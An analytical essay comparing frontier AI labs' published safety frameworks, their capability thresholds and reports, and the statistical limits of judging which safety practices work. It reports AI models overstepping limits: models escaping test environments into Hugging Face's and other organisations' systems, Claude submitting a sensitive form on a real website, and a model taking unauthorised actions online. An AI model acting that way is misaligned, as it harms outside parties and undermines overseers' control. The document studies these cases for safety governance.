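# Comparing frontier AI labs' safety frameworks: how far they differ, what they report and what can be learned

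## What safety frameworks are and which documents labs publish

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if a model has one. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models).

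The frameworks deal with a small set of dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, considers them most useful for risks that a model increases beyond what a search engine already does, and that have a credible path to harm on a very large scale. The harm might also be too fast or too permanent to repair. Makers of most products can learn from accidents and fix the next version, but that would be too late for risks of this kind, so AI companies try to decide in advance what they will do about abilities that no model yet has.

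### The if-then design

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must take certain precautions before going further. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three risk domains, one of which is biological and chemical capabilities. For this domain it sets a capability threshold called High, a level of ability that triggers stronger protection. A model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That wording appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which collects extracts from twelve frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

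OpenAI then has to find out whether a new model is that capable. Testers cannot give novices real pathogens, so they use indirect tests. They may have biology experts write questions, then compare the model's answers with those of experts. Or they may run an uplift trial, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to measure how much better novices do with the model than without it. In both cases, testers must work to draw out everything the model can do, which the field calls elicitation, because a test done with little effort underestimates a strong model.

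OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also writes there that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that a high score on them does not establish that it has. These two ideas are slightly in tension, because if a score is only a lower bound, a low score is weak evidence that the model is under the threshold. OpenAI has responded cautiously, treating models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it.

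If a model reaches High, OpenAI's rule is not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from doing damage, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists specific ones for a very similar biology threshold. Classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous exchanges, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief could copy them and run the model without the classifiers.

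The last step is deciding whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a second threshold. After the capability threshold, which concerns what the model could do without extra protection, the company judges whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to deploy or train further. This judgement has to weigh the model's ability, the likely strength of the safeguards and society's capacity to cope, so two labs could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about releasing it. OpenAI also has a higher capability level, Critical, which requires safeguards during development even if the company does not plan to release the model.

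Not every published framework works this way. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve it examined, but none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere's is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's address a different subject. A count of companies that "have a framework" therefore includes documents that differ in both structure and subject.

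### From two policies to twelve

Anthropic released the first framework on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year with one it labelled a beta. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability, set required protections for each, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

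The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and each agreed to publish a framework for severe risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated page, lists six of them as having published nothing: Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies may have published since. The page tracks only companies that signed the Seoul commitments,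 so it omits any large developer that did not sign, even one with its own policy.

### The current versions

The table lists the latest traceable version of the safety framework at each of seven large developers. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows come from the companies' own documents. The other five come from METR's December 2025 list, so they would not include any revisions made in 2026.

| Company | Safety framework | Version | Date |
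|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | In effect from July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025; rework announced August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list, December 2025 |
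| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No number on METR's list | On METR's list, December 2025 |

The two dated rows show that Anthropic revises its framework far more often than OpenAI. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year, including a full rewrite in February. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promises must first work out which promises applied at the time. OpenAI has not changed its framework since April 2025, although it has said that the framework needs replacing.

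OpenAI made that announcement on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another model it was preparing, Astra, looked like it might reach the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The news site Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

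No successor is known. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra as its first model at the Critical level. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release, but neither the title nor the headings announce a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI made its most serious classification so far under a framework that was more than sixteen months old and that it had already said it would change.

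### What else the labs publish

A safety framework sets out what a company promises to do. Readers have to consult other documents, published on different schedules, to learn what the company did.

The most familiar of these documents is the system card (some labs call it a model card), which a lab publishes with a model to report test results and safety decisions. A system card can change after launch, so two people comparing the same model's card with a rival's may be reading different versions. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and had added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later, it added another appendix about a line of always-on agents that run on the model.

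Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover the whole company, unlike system cards, which each cover a model. Its policy requires a report every three to six months, even if there is no new release, and each report must cover every model publicly deployed as of a stated date. It must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Such a model would not normally have a system card, because Anthropic has not launched it.

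Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also differs in form. Its section on misaligned models is a chain of numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists the argument's limitations and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Because the section reads more like an argument than a table of scores, it is easier to dispute but harder to compare with another company's numbers.

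Two other kinds of document matter for a comparison. The first is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its protections. Anthropic says these are targets on which it will grade itself publicly, not firm commitments, so counting them as promises would overstate what it has bound itself to do. The second is the standalone account of things that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, for instance, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic presented the account as part of an effort to report on model behaviour more often than system cards and risk reports allow. Such accounts come closest to recording outcomes, meaning what happened rather than what a company promised or measured in a test, but they depend on what the company looks for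 and chooses to disclose.

### Two rulebooks at one company

Since late 2025, some labs have kept a second framework for legal purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for something similar. Anthropic produced a separate compliance framework in December 2025. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

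OpenAI's two documents are nearly the same on biology, where the second and third of the legal document's three tiers repeat the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. But the legal document has four risk domains, while the Preparedness Framework has three. It adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and makes AI self-improvement part of a broader domain, loss of control. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal document applies to models that OpenAI has released and only in some cases to internal ones, whereas the Preparedness Framework's Critical level applies during development.

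Consider what this does to a simple question: does OpenAI cover manipulation, as Google DeepMind does? Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation in its main framework. Someone who reads only OpenAI's main framework will answer no. Someone who reads both of OpenAI's documents will answer yes, and will be right about the heading but rather generous about the content, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, has set no worked-out tiers for it, and thinks that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before. The apparent gap between the two companies depends partly on which PDF the reader opened. (Titles are no guide here. Microsoft's main safety framework is also called the Frontier Governance Framework.)

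How binding a company's promise is also depends on which document contains it. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California act, so a promise that is only in the Preparedness Framework appears to be voluntary.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves statutory definitions to the compliance documents. An accident that killed sixty people could be catastrophic by the figure in OpenAI's legal framework but be far less severe than Anthropic's examples. Anyone comparing the labs therefore has to specify which document they are using for each company before they can say that one lab is stricter than another.

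These details matter beyond the companies that wrote the frameworks. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy's home page that it wanted an approach to risk that was "exportable", a model for others, and GovAI notes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union. The labs differ in what they promise, how they test and how often they report, and the incidents of 2026 provide some outcomes to compare with those differences. Copying a practice makes sense if it works, so the question is whether differences between labs can show which practices work.

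## What a comparison between labs needs before it can show what works

Suppose Lab A screens its model's answers for help with biological weapons and Lab B does not, and after two years only Lab B has had a serious misuse case. Screening could explain the difference, but so could Lab B having ten times as many users, a more capable model, a bigger team looking for misuse, or just bad luck, and the two labs' records alone can't show which explanation is right.

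According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain. Outside checks on compliance also remain limited, it says, because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. Better disclosure would fix some of these problems, but it would not settle the argument about Lab A and Lab B, which is about causes, because even a complete record of what happened can leave the cause uncertain.

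### Four requirements

An analyst can credit a practice with preventing harm only if the labs differ in that practice and count the harm in the same way. The analyst also needs to know how much activity each count covers and have some way to rule out other explanations.

To show what works, a comparison needs labs that differ in what they do, which can depart from what they write. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. A comparison based on written rules would have misclassified Anthropic on elicitation. The difference between labs also has to last. Anthropic says that some other companies now run classifiers against biological weapons much like its own, and once every lab has them, there will be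 no lab without them to compare.

A comparison has to count the same kind of event at each lab, and each lab has to look for it equally hard. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its test records and on July 30 reported three cases in which Claude had got into the systems of outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A tally on July 25 would have shown a break-in at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, although all three of Anthropic's had already happened. Incidents that a lab finds but doesn't disclose distort the count in the same way.

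Comparing labs' incident rates requires knowing their exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate depends on which activity is counted. Anthropic found the first three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model runs, in which it thought Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test, a rate of one in 47,000. A fourth then turned up in transcripts that the first search had missed, so Anthropic scanned about 481 million, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found nothing else as serious, which makes the rate one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they describe the same company and nearly the same events. The smaller denominator is closer to the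 right one, since most of the 481 million runs offered little chance of such a break-in, but it left out a real incident. If another lab published only a count of incidents, readers could not tell whether it had done better or worse than Anthropic.

A comparison also has to account for confounders, the other differences between labs that could explain the result. Money is probably the worst. A rich lab can train stronger models, attract more users, and pay for a larger safety staff and a fuller policy. Stronger models can do more damage, so the labs with the fullest policies could have the most incidents even if every clause of those policies helps, while a small lab with a weak model and no policy has none. The natural fix is to compare only labs whose models are about equally capable, but those labs also tend to have similar budgets and policies, so there is less difference in their practices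 to compare.

### Why labs make awkward cases

Assigning practices to labs at random would deal with confounders, but nobody can do that, so analysts have to compare labs as they are. Political scientists face the same problem when they compare countries. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, called the comparison of a few cases "only a very imperfect substitute" for an experiment and summed up its main problem as "many variables, small number of cases".

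There are too few AI labs with safety frameworks for a comparison to show which practices work. Four yes-or-no practices can combine in sixteen ways, and METR counted only twelve companies with a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to assess twelve frameworks. A careful comparison would also hold constant model strength, user numbers and other factors that these practices and criteria don't include.

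Lijphart proposed four remedies: find more cases, merge variables that measure much the same thing, pick cases that are alike in most other respects, and concentrate on the variables that matter most. These are of limited help here. An analyst could get millions of cases by counting agent runs instead of companies, but all the runs at one lab share a security team, so they are not fully independent. Similarly, all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside contractor, with the same kind of configuration error, so it is unclear whether to count them as four incidents or one.

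Another problem with merging variables is that labs adopt practices in bundles, so a merged variable can't show which practices help. In October 2024 Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3, the package of protections it would need for more dangerous models. The plans had four layers of defence against misuse and seventeen kinds of security control, including staff vetting, code review and fake model weights as bait for thieves. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. An analyst can treat the package as a single variable and ask whether labs that have it do better. A positive answer would be useful to a lab that could afford the whole package, but a smaller lab that could afford only three of the measures would still not know which three to choose.

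The labs also influence one another, so they are not independent cases. Anthropologists know a version of this as Galton's problem. If two neighbouring peoples share a pair of customs because both borrowed them from a third, they are not two separate pieces of evidence that the customs belong together. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Much of this copying is deliberate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt one another's published safety methods. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. Shared legal requirements also make frameworks more alike. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance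 Framework around Californian and European rules that cover its rivals too. All this may well be good for safety, but it makes the effect of a practice harder to measure, because if the practice spreads in six months, there are only six months in which to compare labs that have it with labs that don't.

One lab's conduct can also change the risk at another, which statisticians call spillover or interference. Competitor clauses in safety frameworks make a lab's commitments depend partly on what other labs do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors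 can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it commits to match their overall level of protection, and to delay development if necessary. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. GovAI feared this kind of spillover from Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which it thought others might use as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

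A comparison between labs can mislead when one lab's choices affect another's record. If Lab B's careless release leads Lab A to relax its safeguards, and Lab A then has an incident, the incident counts against Lab A even though Lab B's carelessness contributed to it. The comparison therefore understates the value of care. Spillover can also bias the comparison in the other direction. People whom Lab A's filters turn away may take their requests to Lab B, which improves Lab A's record and worsens Lab B's without changing the total amount of misuse, so the comparison overstates what the filters achieved. There is no general reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

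Finally, the policies change often. Going by the dates in Anthropic's changelog, the four versions in force between February 24 and July 8, 2026 lasted 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. If serious incidents happened once a year, we would expect only about 0.12 of them during even the longest of these periods. Several of the revisions were too small to treat as new policies, so whoever makes the comparison has to decide which changes count, preferably before looking at the incidents.

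### How many incidents it would take

A hypothetical example can set all of those problems aside. Two groups of labs have perfect reporting and are alike except for one practice, which cuts serious incidents by half. Each group has six lab-years of experience, such as three labs over two years, where a lab-year is one lab operating for one year. Labs without the practice average one serious incident per lab-year, so the expected counts are six incidents without the practice and three with it.

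If there are only nine incidents in total, the effect of a practice that halves the incident rate would be hard to tell from luck. If the practice made no difference, each incident would be equally likely to fall on the side with the practice or the side without it. A split of 7 to 2 or more lopsided, in either direction, would then happen 18% of the time, and a split of 8 to 1 or 9 to 0 would happen 3.9% of the time. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the split has to be at least 8 to 1 to count as evidence of a difference. But if the practice truly halves the rate, each incident has a two-thirds chance of falling on the side without it, and a study would find a split that lopsided only about 14% of the time.

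A stronger practice is easier to detect, but a comparison of this size would still miss it about half the time. If the practice prevented nine in ten incidents, the expected counts would be 6 without it and 0.6 with it. With seven incidents in total, only a 7 to 0 split would be statistically significant, and the chance of that is about one in two. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a practice that halves incidents, analysts would need around 70 incidents, or about 47 lab-years on each side. With six labs on each side, that would take nearly eight years, by which time the models and probably the practices would be unrecognisable.

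Imperfect reporting makes this worse, because a lab that finds only half of its incidents reports the same number as it would if it had halved them and found every one.

A comparison may find that neither group of labs has had any of the catastrophes that the frameworks mainly exist to prevent, but a clean record can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a group of labs goes 20 lab-years without a catastrophe. If the true yearly rate at each lab is r, the chance of seeing none is e^(−20r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.15. The record is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of 0.15 a year, or about one catastrophe per lab every seven years. Six labs at that rate would average nearly one a year between them. The upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials (here, lab-years), a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability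 of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article addressed mainly to surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and recommends it as a guard against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand a year, the labs would need 3,000 lab-years without a catastrophe.

The limit is not a best estimate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, think a cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it as one in a later decision. They argue that when nobody has seen an event, analysts should state what they already believe about its likelihood and update that belief with the data. Analysts who assume they know nothing still have to choose how to express that ignorance, and the choice affects the result. For 20 lab-years without a catastrophe,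 two standard ways of expressing it give expected rates of about 4.5% and 2.4% a year.

The rule of three is especially poor for comparing labs. If one lab has gone five years without a catastrophe and a group of others has gone 20 lab-years without one, the upper limits are 0.6 and 0.15 catastrophes per lab-year, and the group seems four times as safe only because it has four times the exposure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar objection to using the rule to compare medical treatments, where the results can become incoherent.

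### What a few cases can teach

Twelve companies can still learn from one another, but for these reasons the most useful lessons will mostly not be estimates of how much a practice reduces harm.

A single case can show that a practice is feasible. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place without waiting for anyone else and at reasonable cost to the company. If that is right, another large lab cannot easily argue that such protections are impossible. The case is much weaker evidence that a small lab could afford them, because Anthropic gave no cost figure. It also doesn't show whether the protections have stopped an attack. Anthropic warns that a company may not be able to reach the next levels alone, and cites a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

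Labs can also learn from individual cases, without any statistics, what a practice's drawbacks are and where it fails. Anthropic used to run its full set of tests every three months, but moved to every six because, in its experience, the shorter interval led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. It also supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biology, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models became available before the trial finished. The trial is the more worrying case because it suggests that one of the better methods for measuring uplift may be too slow for the current pace of releases.

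The philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference is a way to look for causes when there are few cases. It compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one, where something happens in the first and not in the second. Mill thought this hopeless for politics, because no two societies are alike enough. Lijphart considered that too strict and recommended getting as close to the ideal as possible, often by looking inside a single country. North Dakota and Manitoba make a better comparison of presidential and cabinet government than the United States and Britain do. For AI, the equivalent is to compare teams, products or tools inside one lab. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes such a case. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its classifiers for biological weapons and compared it with the outsiders who attacked those classifiers for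 rewards between April and September 2026. Its goal was for the system to at least match the outsiders' combined findings, and it declared the goal met. Anthropic judged the result itself, and it measured the weaknesses found, which is only indirect evidence of harm prevented. But the company, the period and the target were the same on both sides, and no comparison between labs can match all three.

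Process tracing follows the chain of causes through a single event, checking each link for the traces it should have left. Anthropic attributes the break-ins it reported in July 2026 to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the model: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The security link is easy to check, because Claude could not have reached outside systems if the contractor's test environment had been sealed as intended. If motivated reasoning played a part, the transcripts should show Claude coming across signs that its targets were real and explaining them away. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but in that case the testers had deliberately given it internet access. So this kind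 of behaviour does not require an accidental connection, and sealing the test environments would leave part of the problem in place. Two cases are enough to learn this, but not to learn how often the behaviour happens.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn when they have very little experience to draw on. They can examine a rare event in more depth, or they can simulate it. At a lab, people with different jobs and interests could study the full record of one incident. Testers could also put a model back into the same situation many times with one detail changed, which air-crash investigators cannot do with a crew.

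Near misses also provide evidence, but they are hard to interpret. According to an airline study summarised by Claims Journal (2015), people can take a near miss either as proof that the system works or as a sign that it is vulnerable. If a model tries and fails to escape a test environment, the security team and the alignment team may draw opposite conclusions from the same log, and both may be right. March and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract of *Learning from samples of one or fewer* that methods for learning from so few cases guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge.

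### Before and after at one lab

The most practical causal comparison may be between a lab and its own past. Lijphart thought that comparing the same country at two times generally controls for other differences better than comparing two similar countries, although "the same country is not really the same at different times". This problem is greater for AI labs, because their models will change within a year even if the founders and the office may not.

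A comparison also has to account for timing, because labs tend to change their practices just after something has gone wrong. If a lab averages one incident a year, has three by bad luck and then overhauls its security, the best forecast for the following year is one incident, even if the overhaul does nothing. Anthropic made a number of changes in the month after its July disclosure. If it has fewer incidents next year, those changes may be the reason, but so may chance, a better model or the contractor's repairs. A rise in recorded incidents would be just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic is now looking harder for them.

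A lab can make a new safeguard's effect easier to measure if it plans ahead. It could introduce the safeguard in some products first and the rest later, choosing the order at random if possible. It could run the old and new safeguards on the same model for a month, to separate the effect of the safeguard from that of a model change. It could keep its method of searching for incidents fixed, or apply the new method to old records. Outsiders can check whether the incident rate also changed at a lab that made no change over the same period, provided that the first lab's safeguard did not affect the second lab's rate.

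### Tests for a claim that a practice works

A claim that one lab's practice prevents more harm than another's should pass all of these:

- The labs behaved differently, according to evidence beyond their policy documents, for long enough that an incident could reasonably have occurred.
- Each lab would have found and disclosed the event in question if it had happened there.
- The count has a denominator, and it covers activity in which the event was possible.
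- The labs' models were of similar capability at the time, or the analyst has allowed for the difference.
- Neither copying nor a rival's conduct offers an equally good explanation.
- The gap is too big for luck. With equal exposure and five incidents or fewer, no split can pass at the 5% level, not even 5 to 0.

Claims about feasibility, cost and mechanism need much less evidence than claims about what works. To show that a practice is feasible, it is enough that one lab has done it, preferably with confirmation from someone outside the lab. A claim about cost should come with a number. An explanation of how something failed needs a record that would have looked different if the explanation were wrong. One incident at a lab with good monitoring does not prove that monitoring doesn't work. Lijphart warned against rejecting a hypothesis because of one contrary case, and admitted that he had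 done so himself because of the Netherlands.

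## How far the written thresholds and promised responses differ

METR checked the twelve published policies for nine elements, most recently in December 2025. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some kind of accountability and a way to update the policy, and eleven say how they will protect model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine say when or how often they will test. Only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full ability during testing.

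Promises to stop are about as common as thresholds. Nine companies give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI give conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere gives none.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements, and Cohere has four. The count doesn't distinguish among the six companies with all nine, and it can miss a change in what a clause promises. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, dropping a general promise to pause. The current version still lists circumstances in which Anthropic would delay development, so a new count might well still include that element.

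### Three dangers at three labs

The table paraphrases the current thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Lower" and "higher" refer to the order within each company's own framework, so two entries in the same row may not be equally demanding. The last column comes from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which appeared in April, after METR's count.

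| Risk domain | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | High: meaningfully helps such people create known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Biology and chemistry, higher | Lets a well-funded team develop a novel weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human involved | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
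| Cyberattack, lower | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or otherwise removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale | None |
| Cyberattack, higher | None | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
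| AI research, lower | None | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates |
| AI research, higher | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Can fully automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost |

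Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds for biology are nearly the same. The main difference is that Anthropic's covers making or obtaining a weapon and using it, while OpenAI's covers only creating one. A model that could help a student grow a pathogen, but not spread it, might cross OpenAI's threshold first.

The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. All three baselines are fixed, which probably matters more than the choice of year. If a lab compared each new model with last year's, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any one model crossing the threshold.

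The names of risk levels are a poor guide to how labs' thresholds compare. Microsoft and OpenAI both have levels called High and Critical. In the extracts that METR collected, a model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to build a known biological weapon is Critical at Microsoft but would only be High at OpenAI, where Critical requires a dangerous new threat or a model that can do the whole job itself.

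The labs set different numerical thresholds for the acceleration of AI research. Suppose automation tripled the pace of AI progress for a year. That would cross Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling, and presumably Google DeepMind's lower one. It would not meet OpenAI's Critical test for speed, which is a fivefold acceleration over 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's doubling means two years' progress in one, so in its example, effective computing power that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic also decided in July 2026 that the overall pace has to rise. The threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, however much of the work the tools were doing.

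The frameworks differ most on cyber capabilities. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described the ability that worried the company, such as discovering chains of unknown software flaws, but left the threshold and safeguards to be set later. Version 3.0 removed the passage, and none of the four revisions since has added a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic still tests for cyber ability but has made no policy commitment to act on the results. GovAI found no explanation for the removal and suggested that Anthropic may have come to think such risks unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, later events count against that view. By September 2026, OpenAI had designated a model Critical for cyberattack, and Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its own models.

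### Ability or expected harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. A model that can break into reasonably well-defended small companies without human help would reach OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind would also have to ask how much damage the model adds. If criminals already break into as many such companies as they can extort, the model may save them labour without adding much harm, in which case it would not cross Google DeepMind's threshold.

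A mediocre model that can't attack a well-defended system could still add a great deal of harm by helping a million people write more convincing scam emails. An ability threshold is easier to check, because testers can set the model a task and see whether it succeeds. A harm threshold is closer to what people care about, but to apply it a lab needs to know about criminals and defenders as well as its own model.

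The labs do not divide neatly into those that base thresholds on a model's ability and those that base them on its contribution. OpenAI's lower biology threshold covers both, because it includes a comparison with older tools. Google DeepMind's highest AI research threshold, full automation of a team, is about ability.

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes. Its original framework defined thresholds by how far AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, such as a small group acquiring the skills for complex biological work. A model's skill at a task would not count if textbooks or ordinary software would do just as well. The successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps this approach, which Meta calls "outcomes-led". xAI relies heavily on scores in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. These thresholds are the easiest for outsiders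 to check, but they become outdated quickly. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known cyber benchmark as a measure of risk because leading models already scored about 93% on it.

### Putting the thresholds in a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to convert these thresholds into something that labs and auditors could compare. For cyber and biology, their unit is expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then sum this added harm across all types of attack and multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the lab releases the model.

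In an example with invented numbers, criminals make 100,000 ransomware attempts a year on small companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The baseline harm is 100,000 × 0.02 × $200,000, or $400 million. A new model raises the number of attempts to 150,000 and the success rate to 4%, which brings the total to $1.2 billion, an increase of $800 million.

That figure is for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, which has a release factor of 1. If the company restricts the model to vetted customers and this cuts the factor to 0.05, the added harm is $40 million. If the company publishes the weights, so that anyone can remove the safeguards, and this raises the factor to 2, the added harm is $1.6 billion. Under a limit of $1 billion, the company could therefore offer the model to the public but not publish its weights. The model's status under OpenAI's High threshold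 would be the same in all three cases, because its abilities are the same.

Most attacks have several steps that must all work, so an attack's success rate is the product of the success rates of its steps. With five steps that each succeed 80% of the time, about 33% of attacks succeed. At 90% per step, about 59% succeed, so a model that is slightly better at every step can be much more dangerous overall.

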